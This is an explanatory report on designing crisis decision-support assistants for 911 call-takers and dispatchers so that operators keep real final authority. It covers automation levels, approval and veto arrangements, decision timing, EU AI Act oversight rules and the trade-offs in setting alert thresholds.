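# Human-in-the-Loop Design for Crisis Decision Support: Keeping Final Authority with the Operator While the Assistant Adapts

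## What a crisis assistant does and what final authority means

A crisis assistant is software that interprets incoming information about an emergency and offers alerts or suggestions to the person handling it. That person, the operator, may be a call-taker, a dispatcher, an incident commander at the scene or a worker in a control room. Human-in-the-loop design means building this software so that the operator decides what happens. This is harder when the assistant adapts, meaning that its behaviour changes with use, the operator's condition or a new version of the model inside it. After such a change, what the operator has learned about when to trust the assistant may no longer apply.

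### One call, from first words to dispatch

In an invented example, a woman dials 911, the US emergency number, and says in Spanish that her father has collapsed in the kitchen. He will not wake, and he is making a snoring sound.

Software can help from the caller's first sentence by transcribing her speech and translating it into English. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *How Is AI Being Integrated Into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025) lists Orleans Parish, Louisiana, among the centres that do this live. According to the list, the tools let staff process calls 70% faster because no outside translator has to join the line, but it gives no method for the figure. Transcription and translation also involve judgement. A snoring sound from an unconscious man can be a sign that his heart has stopped. If the English text describes him as "breathing heavily",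 the call-taker may not recognise the cardiac arrest.

Next, the assistant can alert. The simplest version looks for keywords in the transcript. CISA reports that in Hamilton County, Tennessee, these detections notify a supervisor, who can then listen to the call live. A more ambitious version warns the call-taker when the whole conversation suggests a cardiac arrest, as the assistant did in a randomised trial in Copenhagen. The assistant can also rank the call, placing it above a broken wrist and below a house fire in the queue for ambulances. It can suggest a next question (is his chest rising?), a set of instructions for chest compressions, or a particular ambulance. It can also act by sending that ambulance itself.

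AI assistants already routinely handle calls alone on non-emergency lines. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an assistant processes up to 40% of calls to administrative lines, according to CISA, and Charleston County, South Carolina, has an AI call-taker named Matthew for similar work. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) describes short-staffed centres handing non-emergency calls to AI, and Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports a phased rollout at Westcomm Regional Dispatch. A call like the one about the collapsed father can still reach these lines, because people in trouble sometimes ring the wrong number, and the assistant then has to recognise the emergency before any operator hears the call.

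By the time an ambulance leaves, the call-taker may have made only one obvious decision, to send help at top priority. Software may have shaped several smaller decisions before that, including how to interpret what the caller said and which question to ask next. A design that protects the call-taker's authority only over the final dispatch leaves those earlier decisions unprotected.

### Who decides, and with what

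Final authority is the power to decide what happens, together with the time, information and means to use it. A dispatcher who is allowed to reject a suggestion, but has two seconds to do so and no way to hear the caller, does not have final authority in practice.

Engineers usually describe the human's role by its position relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) defines these positions for power grids, transport and other infrastructure, and the definitions also apply to call centres. With a human in the loop, the system "cannot proceed without approval" on high-impact or safety-critical actions. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and may interrupt it, override it or take back control.

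An in-the-loop assistant proposes an ambulance for the father in the kitchen and sends it only after the call-taker confirms. An on-the-loop assistant sends the ambulance after a veto window of, say, ten seconds unless someone presses stop. If the call-taker spends those ten seconds telling the daughter where to put her hands, nobody is free to use the veto. An override is any decision by the operator that goes against a suggestion or stops an action the assistant has begun.

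Sharma and Pursiainen add a further arrangement, human in command, in which people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds and the AI works only within them. They assign this arrangement, rather than step-by-step approval, to crisis management and disaster recovery. The choice makes sense for a regional blackout, where the hard questions are about trade-offs and nobody could approve every switch. It fits a single 911 call less well, because even with limits the agency has set in advance, the call-taker still needs authority over decisions about the patient during the call.

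An operator with final authority can still rely on the assistant too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting wrong suggestions, as when the assistant mislabels the snoring as a fall with a head injury and the call-taker goes along with it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring suggestions that are right. For example, a call-taker might dismiss a correct warning of cardiac arrest because the last six were false, which may be an entirely reasonable response to those false alarms. Where operators have grown used to alerts, the absence of one also acts as a suggestion that nothing is wrong.

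Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated suggestion replace looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It is a cause of over-reliance, not a synonym for it. An operator who has stopped listening for the snoring is still right on every call the assistant gets right, so a good record can hide the habit for a long time.

### What it means for the assistant to adapt

"The system learns" covers at least three different things, and they call for different controls.

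An assistant can adapt to the present incident or to the operator's workload. For example, as reports arrive from a chemical leak, it can drop the fact sheets for substances that no longer fit the symptoms. When the operator falls behind, it can show two lines instead of two pages. The data needed for such workload adjustments is already becoming available in call centres. CISA describes supervisors in North Central Texas testing a program that flags when a call-taker has handled several tragic calls or has stayed a long time on a stressful one. An assistant could use the same signal to change what the call-taker sees, but that would be a much larger step than informing a supervisor, as the program does now.

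It can adapt to an operator's or a team's past choices. Imagine a dispatch room that keeps declining the suggestion to send a second crew to falls among the elderly, mostly because crews are scarce that winter. An assistant that treats each refusal as a correction will gradually stop offering the second crew. By spring there are crews to spare and no suggestion, and nobody ever decided on the policy now in force. (CISA lists AI that learns from previous incidents and suggests response options, though under the heading of training rather than live calls.)

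The assistant can also change because someone installs a new version. If a vendor retrains the speech model, the cardiac-arrest alert may start to fire earlier, or on different words, for every operator at once, even though none of them did anything to cause it. New content can have the same effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*, published by APCO International, an association of public-safety communications staff, records a June 2026 agreement with the company GovWorx to add APCO's call-handling protocols to an existing assistant, CommsCoach ASSIST. Such a change may well be an improvement, but a call-taker who knew the old prompts still has to learn the new ones.

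These differences matter when something goes wrong. Adjustments to one incident can end with that incident. A new version has an installation date, and the centre can return to the old version if it has kept it. Learning from past choices builds up in small steps, so there is no single point to return to, and the operators who should catch an error are the same people whose behaviour produced it.

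### An early assistant for emergency managers

Researchers combined the first two kinds of adaptation in a prototype well before today's language models. *A cognitive architecture for emergency response* (Meneguzzi, Oh and colleagues, 2012) describes the prototype, ANTICO (from "Anytime Cognition"), and a scenario in which it assists a manager coordinating the response to a sarin attack on Union Station in Washington. The manager does not know at first that the gas is sarin, and another chemical in the scenario causes some of the same symptoms but needs a different response.

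ANTICO worked from a map of the tasks in the emergency plan, with a probability for each move from one task to the next. It could not see directly which task the manager was on, so it inferred this from mouse clicks and incoming messages. After observations z₁ to zₜ, the probability that the manager is on task s is

b(s) = p(z₁, …, zₜ and sₜ = s) / Σₛ′ p(z₁, …, zₜ and sₜ = s′)

that is, the probability of seeing those clicks and messages and being on task s, divided by the same quantity summed over every task. At one point in the team's example the result was 0.88 for dispatching an ambulance to a sarin attack and 0.12 for dispatching one to the other gas. From such estimates the program predicted the next tasks and fetched material for them early, such as contact details for the hazardous-materials unit.

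A second component treated the manager's attention as a queue of jobs with deadlines. If the estimated chance of missing a deadline passed a threshold, the program classed the manager as overloaded. It suggested a short, medium or long version of each document based on that assessment, but the manager could still pick another length or open any source directly. The program also recorded whether the manager had used what it offered, as feedback for later improvement.

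Trained emergency managers were hard to get, so Meneguzzi and colleagues evaluated the program without human participants. They simulated 100,000 passes through the workflow and counted only reading time. A person who reads W words a minute needs 250P/W minutes for a task that requires P pages of 250 words each, and W averaged 290. The simulated manager read a summary when the program guessed the manager's needs correctly, and read both the irrelevant summary and the proper section of the plan when it guessed wrongly. Assisted and unassisted managers took about the same time when the program was right 20% of the time, and at 40% most runs were faster with help. The team concluded that the potential gains were significant even with a program that fails more than half the time.

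That conclusion depends on the generous assumption that the simulated manager always notices when the material is irrelevant and goes back to the plan. An error therefore only adds a little reading, and over-reliance cannot occur in the model. With a real manager, the dangerous case is when the sarin page looks right, but the gas is something else and nobody opens the plan.

### Why crises are a hard case

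The most obvious difficulty is time. In the sarin scenario, responders should reach the site within 10 to 15 minutes, which leaves the manager about five minutes to diagnose the attack and call the right units. The longest plan sections in the ANTICO simulation ran to six pages, which take just over five minutes to read at average speed, so the manager cannot check the summary against the source and still meet the deadline. An operator advised to "verify before accepting" may not have time to do so, and has even less time on a cardiac-arrest call.

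Crises are also rare. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems cope best with variation represented in their training data, whereas crises bring cascading failures and surprises from outside those data. In a new situation, a system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. The person usually assigned to catch these failures has not seen a nerve-gas attack either. Sharma and Pursiainen also argue that stress, information overload and cognitive bias degrade human judgement in these conditions, narrowing attention and reducing tolerance for complexity. People keep an advantage in reading context and in reframing a problem that no longer fits the plan. Whether they can use that advantage depends partly on how much attention the assistant requires at that moment, since each alert interrupts them.

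Many actions in a crisis cannot be reversed. A dispatcher can recall an ambulance, although anyone who needed it in the meantime may be harmed by the delay, but no one can undo a fire crew's exposure to sarin. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that the wrong response to an invisible agent might do more damage than no response, because it can turn responders into casualties. An undo button, the standard safeguard in office software, is of little use for such actions.

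The last difficulty, which gets less attention but matters most for an assistant that learns, is that operators often find out late, or never, whether they were right. The call-taker hangs up when the crew arrives, and the diagnosis is made hours later at the hospital and kept in someone else's records. Sharma and Pursiainen note that in larger disasters, cause and effect may become clear only afterwards, if at all. The software can immediately record whether the operator accepted, dismissed or ignored its suggestion, and ANTICO's feedback was of this type. A program that learns from such feedback learns what operators tend to do under pressure, which only partly matches what they should do.

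### How widely emergency centres use these tools

The most recent figures for the United States come from a December 2026 survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are "using, piloting or evaluating AI". That figure includes centres that are only assessing a tool, so the share in live use is lower by an unknown amount. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) gives a higher figure for the same research, presumably because "exploring" includes centres that have not yet begun an evaluation. APCO International ran the survey with RapidSOS, which sells software to emergency centres. RapidSOS's involvement is a reason not to quote the larger figure as adoption, though it does not justify discarding the survey.

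Respondents gave priority to using AI for call transcription, automation of non-emergency calls and live translation, and Carey reports broad agreement that AI will never replace human public safety workers. An earlier survey suggests why centres are interested in AI. NENA's *ICYMI* (2025) announced it as a joint project of the vendor Carbyne and NENA, another association of 911 professionals; 1,379 people answered. According to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, 74% of them reported open positions, 58% reported difficulties in hiring, and burnout was their top staffing concern.

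The priorities in the 2026 survey do not include tools that advise an operator on what to do in a live emergency, but Seattle's fire department used AI on medical 911 calls for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). Common rules are still being developed. APCO International announced in October 2025 that it would write a best-practice standard for AI in emergency centres, covering technology, training, ethics and law.

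## Deciding what the operator must approve

A centre that adopts an assistant has to decide which of the assistant's possible actions need an operator's approval first. If it doesn't, the vendor's default settings will apply. A single rule for the whole system is too coarse, because one call can involve decisions as different as looking up an address and diverting an ambulance from another patient.

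### Stages and levels of automation

Most schemes for dividing work between people and machines go back to a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) reproduce its ten levels in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself. It always informs the person at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and decides whether to do so at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

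In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added another dimension by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They pointed out that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the call about the collapsed father, transcription is part of acquiring information, recognising a cardiac arrest is part of analysis, choosing an ambulance is selecting an action, and sending it is carrying that action out.

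The stages matter because the ten levels mainly describe the last two stages. An assistant could transcribe the call, diagnose the patient and choose the ambulance unaided, then wait for the call-taker's approval. This is only level 5, but the call-taker would be approving a conclusion that rests entirely on the software's interpretation of the call.

Gao and colleagues also report that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman considers the single scale outdated and possibly dangerous because it assumes that more automation must mean less human control. He treats automation and human control as separate axes. An assistant that drafts a complete dispatch order and lets the call-taker change any line with one key would score high on both. His objection is a fair reason to use the levels to describe designs without treating a low level as proof of safety.

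### Listing, rating and choosing

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed judging a design first by its effects on the operator (workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill) and then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors. In emergency work it is more practical to start with the consequences of errors, because they often rule out some designs before there is a prototype to test.

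The first step is to list the decisions, starting from the assistant's first involvement in the incident. The list should include the small decisions that come before dispatch, such as how to word the transcript.

The centre then rates each decision on its reversibility, the time available, the harm from acting wrongly, and the harm from acting late. Reversibility depends on who could undo the action, how fast, and what damage would remain. The time available runs from when the assistant could first raise the matter to when acting no longer helps. The two harm ratings often support opposite choices, and a combined "risk" score would hide that.

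The ratings point to one of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the assistant does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Shows facts and proposes nothing | The decision turns on things the assistant cannot sense or often gets wrong |
| Suggestion (levels 2–4) | Offers options; the operator acts with the usual tools | The operator has time to compare options |
| Approval required (level 5) | Prepares the action and waits for a yes | A wrong act costs a lot or nobody can undo it, and the operator can answer in time |
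| Veto window (level 6) | Announces the action and goes ahead unless the operator objects | Delay costs more than a wrong act, and the window allows a considered answer |
| Automatic action (level 7) | Acts at once and always informs the operator | Delay costs a lot, the operator can undo the act cheaply, and there is no time to ask |

Levels 8 to 10 have no place in an emergency centre, since nobody can override an action they do not know about.

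None of the five fits an irreversible action that would be very harmful if wrong and has to happen before anyone could answer. No screen design gives the operator authority over such an action. The centre can find ways to get an answer faster, add a second operator, or set a default in advance. If it sets a default, the person who wrote that rule is making the real decision, and the rule should carry their name.

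A short calculation helps in choosing the default. Let p be the probability that the assistant's proposal is right, W the cost of acting wrongly and D the cost of failing to act when action was needed. If nobody answers in time, acting costs (1 − p)W on average and waiting costs pD. Acting is the cheaper default when

p > W / (W + D)

Suppose sending an unnecessary ambulance does 1 unit of harm and failing to send a needed one does 30. Acting is then the better default whenever the proposal has more than about a 3% chance of being right. If a mistaken action does 60 units of harm and failing to act when needed does 40, the threshold is 60%. These numbers are invented, and a centre short of ambulances would assign much more harm to sending one unnecessarily. It is harder to estimate p, the probability that the proposal is right. A centre can estimate it for cardiac arrests from thousands of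 calls, but there may be no past cases of a gas attack, and a new version of the model can change p overnight. Where p is a guess, the centre can still use the formula to calculate how likely the assistant's proposal must be to be right before acting is the better default.

The next table applies the procedure to the call about the father and to an invented chlorine leak at a swimming pool. The ratings are illustrative.

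| Decision | Can someone undo it? | Time available | Cost of a wrong act | Cost of delay | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the caller's words | Yes, while the caller is on the line | Seconds | A missed symptom | The call stalls | Automatic, with the original voice still audible |
| Treat the call as a cardiac arrest | Yes | Under a minute | A few unneeded questions or chest compressions | Possibly the patient's life | Suggestion |
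| Send the nearest free ambulance | Yes | A minute or two | One crew busy for a while | Possibly the patient's life | Veto window |
| Divert an ambulance from another patient | In part | A minute or two | The other patient waits | This patient waits | Approval required |
| Stop a fire engine short of the gas | Yes | Two minutes | A short delay | An exposed crew | Automatic, with notice |
| Shut down a building's ventilation | Not for people who have already breathed the gas | Two minutes | Gas trapped indoors | Gas drawn indoors | Approval required |
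| Send a crew into an unidentified gas | No | Minutes | Dead or injured responders | People inside wait | Information only |

The two ambulance decisions show why the list has to be detailed. Most specifications would list "Dispatch an ambulance" as a single item, but sending a free vehicle and diverting a busy one need different arrangements.

### What gives the operator real authority

An approval button gives the operator permission to decide, but five conditions determine whether she has the means to. A specification can omit most of these conditions without anyone noticing.

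The call-taker needs enough time to notice the proposal, understand it and answer, even when another caller is shouting in her ear. She also needs information that does not come from the assistant. If she sees only an English transcript in which the father is "breathing heavily", she can check the assistant's reading only against the software's own output. Hearing the snoring on the line or asking a colleague who speaks Spanish would give her an independent check.

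An operator who refuses a suggestion also needs another workable way to act. A dispatcher who rejects the proposed ambulance has a much better choice if she can dispatch by the ordinary method, with skills she still practises, than if she faces a blank form. A NASA simulation is a good model. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had pilots supervise four drones over a simulated wildfire using a library of "plays", packaged actions such as returning to base or landing at once. When the estimated risk to the mission passed a threshold, the assistant recommended a play. The pilot could inspect it, change it, run it or pick another, and could type "why" to get the reasons. The same library was available when the assistant was switched off, so a pilot who disagreed with a recommendation could still use any play in it.

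The NASA design did less well on the next condition, that overriding a recommendation should be as easy as accepting it. The software preselected the recommended play for the relevant drones, so accepting it took fewer steps than overriding it. This saves time when the recommendation is right. In a dispatch room, a designer could keep that saving and make overriding as easy by putting the most likely alternative one key away. The system could also wait until after the call to ask for the reason for an override, because a form that appears only when the operator refuses a recommendation discourages disagreement.

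Finally, managers must not penalize operators for overriding the assistant. They can take authority away without touching the software, such as by ranking staff on how often they agree with the assistant. More subtly, they can investigate every override that ended badly but none of the acceptances that did. Operators notice such patterns quickly. A statement like Seattle's, that dispatchers keep ultimate authority, does not settle whether any of the five conditions is met.

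### Counting the seconds

Time is the easiest condition to check before the system is deployed. In the swimming-pool example, 120 seconds from now the ventilation of the sports hall next door will draw in the gas and an approaching fire engine will drive into the cloud. The assistant detects both dangers at once and proposes shutting down the ventilation and stopping the engine a street away. The operator is busy and takes 20 seconds to notice the two proposals, then 55 seconds to read and answer each one.

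The operator decides on the ventilation at 20 + 55 = 75 seconds, which is in time. She decides on the engine at 75 + 55 = 130 seconds, ten seconds after the gas reaches the crew. If both proposals require her approval, she has authority over only one of them, because she can't decide on the other in time.

If noticing takes N seconds and each answer takes R seconds, the operator needs N + nR seconds to decide n proposals. She must finish before the harm occurs at T seconds, so she can decide (T − N)/R proposals, rounded down. Here (120 − 20)/55 is about 1.8, so she can decide one.

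A 30-second veto window, meant to ensure that help arrives even if the operator is slow, would leave her in control of neither action. Both would go ahead at 30 seconds, when she has spent ten seconds reading about the ventilation and has not looked at the engine. For a single proposal, the window would have to last at least 75 seconds and still close early enough for the fans to stop before the gas arrives. For both proposals, it would have to last 130 seconds, which is longer than the time to harm.

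Cutting the time for each answer from 55 to 50 seconds would let her settle both proposals at 120 seconds, with nothing to spare. A second operator would help more, since each could answer one proposal by the 75-second mark. An easier solution is to use the ratings. Stopping the engine is easy to reverse and does little harm if wrong, so the assistant can do it at once and report it. Shutting the ventilation could trap gas with the people inside, so the operator still decides on that, now with 45 seconds to spare.

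Planning around the average of 55 seconds leaves too little time for operators who respond more slowly under pressure. A slow but realistic time, such as one that covers nine out of ten answers, is safer. The calculation also assumes that nothing interrupts the operator's reading, which is optimistic in an emergency centre.

### The approver who absorbs the blame

With the 30-second window, the log would show that the operator received two proposals and objected to neither, which an investigator could read as consent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. The operator takes the blame for something she had little control over, and this protects the rest of the system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

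Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop" in general. They compare its use to greenwashing because the phrase makes a product sound safe without stating what the human does. They draw on Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. Wilson and colleagues add that the label has sometimes carried legal advantages. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, later withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role. European data-protection law grants certain rights only where a decision rests solely on automated processing. In both cases, having a person click "approve" could change an organisation's legal position without changing any decision.

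*Humanwashing* is a conceptual paper with no new data on operators, but it cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies. The review found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. Adding the human lowered performance when the AI was the stronger of the two, but the combination gained when it was not. The better of the two is a high bar for comparison, because in practice a centre does not know beforehand which that will be on a given call. Even so, the finding undermines the assumption that adding an approval step is enough to make a system safer.

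A centre should not give an operator a duty without the means to carry it out, but this is no reason to remove her from decisions where she hears things the assistant does not. A centre can test its design by asking what an operator could have done differently in the time she had. If she could have done nothing differently, responsibility lies with whoever chose the arrangement, and the centre should write that into its incident procedure before the first incident. Investigators also need to know how long each proposal was on the screen and what else the operator was doing, because a record of only "accepted" or "no objection" will always make her appear responsible.

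### Who may change the assistant's role during an incident

An allocation that suits a quiet morning may not suit a night with forty calls waiting. It can vary in two ways. In adaptive automation, the system changes how much it does, for example by sending ambulances itself once it estimates that the dispatcher is overloaded. In adaptable automation, the dispatcher changes how much the system does.

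In her 2022 paper, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, Gloria Calhoun of the US Air Force Research Laboratory favors automation that the operator adjusts over automation that adjusts itself. The experiments that compare the two directly have mixed results. Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012) had participants supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles. Those who set the level of automation themselves were better at detecting changes and more confident in their decisions than those whose system adjusted to their performance, but they also reported a higher workload. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) tested a system that read participants' brain signals and switched a tracking task between manual and automatic. Participants who did the switching themselves performed worse on another task and reported a higher workload than those whose system switched for them.

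Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) compared the approaches in a simulated process plant, under noise and in quiet. No approach led to clearly better performance. Participants with adaptable automation managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose automation responded to their performance experienced more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

The performance results conflict, and the tasks and triggers differ too much to say why. The workload results also conflict, and they seem to depend on what adaptable automation is compared with, since choosing a level is extra work but so is coping with a system that changes by itself. The confidence results favour adaptable automation more consistently, but greater confidence does not mean that operators prefer it or are more accurate. None of the three experiments tested dispatchers or call-takers on live emergencies.

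The NASA drone study comes closer to emergency work but does not settle the matter, because it only compared working with and without an assistant. In a test with ten pilots, Dulchinos and colleagues found no significant difference between the two conditions in performance, workload, situation awareness or trust, although there were signs that the pilots preferred having the assistant. Reported workload was low in both conditions, so the simulation could hardly have shown how an assistant affects someone who is overwhelmed.

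The case for adaptive automation is strongest when a dispatcher is overloaded with calls. She has no attention to spare for a settings menu, so if only she may hand over work, it may not be handed over at all. In the swimming-pool example, requiring her approval for the fire engine would have preserved her formal authority but exposed the crew to chlorine.

The argument against letting the assistant do more when the operator is overloaded is that she is then least likely to notice the change. She may believe that an ambulance is waiting for her approval when it has already left, or wait for the assistant to send one that she is supposed to send herself. The trigger can also be wrong, because a program has to infer overload from signs such as typing speed or unanswered messages, much as ANTICO inferred it from the estimated chance of missing a deadline. An operator who isn't answering messages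 may be concentrating on a critical call.

A workable compromise is to let the assistant reduce its demands on the operator without asking, by shortening texts or holding back routine notices, but to let the operator decide when it gains power to act. If the centre wants a handover to happen without the operator's decision, it can agree on one beforehand for named actions that are easy to reverse. The trigger should be something anyone can verify, such as a proposal that has gone unanswered for 75 seconds, rather than an estimate of the operator's state of mind. The assistant should show the change where the operator is already looking, and she should be able to take the task back in one step. When the pressure seems to ease, the assistant should not return the task without telling her, because she will not do it if she does not know it is hers again.

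### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act allows the systems it classes as high-risk, but it places its heaviest duties on the companies that supply them (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). The Act applies to Copenhagen's emergency service but not to Seattle's.

Human oversight is one of those requirements. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

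- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The article requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm the result. A veto window or automatic action can therefore be lawful in other systems, depending on the risks and the context. The article also doesn't state how much time an operator must have. A supplier could cite a stop button and a 30-second window as evidence of oversight, even though the operator in the swimming-pool example could not have used them. The word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to object, but a centre that wants a specific minimum time will have to calculate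 it. A centre using a dispatch assistant must also define a "safe" halt, because calls keep coming after the software stops.

Deployers also have duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, and keep any logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the system. "Authority" and "support" come closest to the conditions of a working alternative and freedom from penalty, though the article does not spell these out. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That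 criticism applies well to emergency centres, where the deployer controls staffing and workload, and where telling an operator with two callers waiting to stay aware of a bias does little to help.

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes emergency calls and dispatch. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), quotes the list as covering systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", dispatch first responders or set priorities among them, or triage emergency patients. Control rooms for electricity, gas, water, heating and road traffic may come under a separate heading for critical infrastructure.

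Requiring an operator's approval does not take a system off the high-risk list, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. This closes one of the loopholes that Wilson and colleagues worry about. A provider can still claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, and the human's role can help show that a task is of that kind, but adding an approval step alone is not enough.

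The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of which emergency-response tools are high-risk. An assistant that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency is high-risk, even though it only supports the call-taker. So is one that ranks waiting calls while a human decides on priority. Software that transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it does not evaluate or classify the calls. Forecasting where a wildfire might spread is not high-risk either, but recommending where to send crews is. The draft guidelines also exempt a display that shows an on-site commander the casualties' locations and body temperatures, provided that it does not rank the casualties.

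The rules are weakest on transcription, which falls outside the high-risk category even though an error like the mistranslated snoring could determine whether anyone recognises the cardiac arrest. This gap is smaller when transcription feeds another tool, because the European Commission treats systems that together influence a decision as one system. A vendor that sells transcription and cardiac-arrest alerts together should expect the rules to cover both.

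These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them a few days beforehand. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, including most call-handling and dispatch assistants. An assistant that counts as a medical device, as some triage software does, can be high-risk under the Act's rules on regulated products, for which the date is 2 August 2028. A supplier unsure which route applies would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

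The European Union applies the Act to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The grace period applies to the type and model, so a centre could install another copy of an older assistant in 2028 and still benefit. This suits adaptive software poorly, because retraining a model might count as a significant design change and bring all the duties into force at once. Vendors therefore have a reason to leave a known fault unfixed or to describe a major update as minor.

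## Choosing when the assistant alerts the operator

In the worked example, the assistant suggests to the call-taker that the father is in cardiac arrest. The suggestion reaches her as an alert, usually while a frightened person is talking to her. Someone therefore has to decide how likely an arrest must be before the assistant interrupts.

### From a score to an interruption

Copenhagen's emergency medical service ran a cardiac-arrest model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics who take the calls themselves. The model estimated the probability of an arrest for every second of conversation, based on everything said so far (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). When the estimate passed a preset threshold, the system could put a warning on the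 dispatcher's main screen.

To illustrate with invented scores, suppose the threshold is 0.5 in the call about the collapsed father. The score might be 0.05 after "he has collapsed", 0.3 after "he will not wake" and 0.7 once the daughter describes the snoring, at which point the alert appears. If the transcript has "breathing heavily" instead, the score might stay at 0.3 and the call-taker would see no alert. Because the system checks every second, one brief peak is enough to trigger an alert. A designer could require the score to stay high for five seconds, which would remove some false alerts but delay every correct one by five seconds.

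Three measures describe how well a threshold works:

- Sensitivity is the share of real arrests that trigger an alert.
- Specificity is the share of all other calls that trigger none.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct.

A dispatcher mostly experiences the positive predictive value, and that depends heavily on how rare arrests are.

### Why most alerts are wrong

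The Copenhagen model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests that counted for the analysis. Its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4%. The other 167,939 calls were not arrests, so:

true alerts = 0.850 × 1,110 ≈ 940

false alerts = 0.026 × 167,939 ≈ 4,400

positive predictive value = 940 / (940 + 4,400) ≈ 18%

At a specificity of 97.4%, 2.6% of ordinary calls trigger false alerts, and there are so many ordinary calls that false alerts outnumber correct ones by more than four to one. For half the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 99.4%, which means removing almost four in five of the false alerts. Speech recognition has improved much since 2019, and a newer model may reach this level, but a buyer should ask for its specificity.

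A supplier may also report a positive predictive value from a sample with a far higher share of emergencies than a real centre receives. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, tested a Norwegian model on 2,980 recorded calls to the centre in Bergen. It had a sensitivity of 80.6%, a specificity of 79.6% and a positive predictive value of 54.1%. The team had deliberately collected stroke cases, so 23% of the calls in the sample involved strokes, and they warn that this inflates the positive predictive value.

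Bergen handles about 56,000 medical emergency calls a year, and strokes probably make up around 1% of them. At that rate, about 4% of the same model's alerts would be correct, and it would produce roughly 30 false alerts a day. The team had not yet tuned the threshold, so a finished product could perform differently.

### Moving the threshold

A centre can usually choose the threshold. *Machine learning can support dispatchers...* (Byrsell, Claesson and Ringh, 2021) examined a Swedish model at several settings that made it flag suspected cardiac arrests more or less readily. The next table illustrates this choice for the Copenhagen calls. The middle row uses the measured sensitivity and specificity, and the other two rows use invented values.

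| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Arrests flagged | Arrests missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (invented) | 75% | 99.3% | 830 | 280 | 1,180 | 41% |
| As used in Copenhagen | 85.0% | 97.4% | 940 | 170 | 4,400 | 18% |
| Lower (invented) | 92% | 94% | 1,020 | 90 | 10,080 | 9% |

Moving from the higher threshold to the one in use flags 110 more arrests and adds about 3,200 false alerts, or 29 for each extra arrest. Moving to the lower threshold flags another 80 arrests and adds about 70 false alerts for each. The ratio rises because the clearest cases are flagged first, so a centre should look at how many false alerts come with the next arrest flagged, not at the average.

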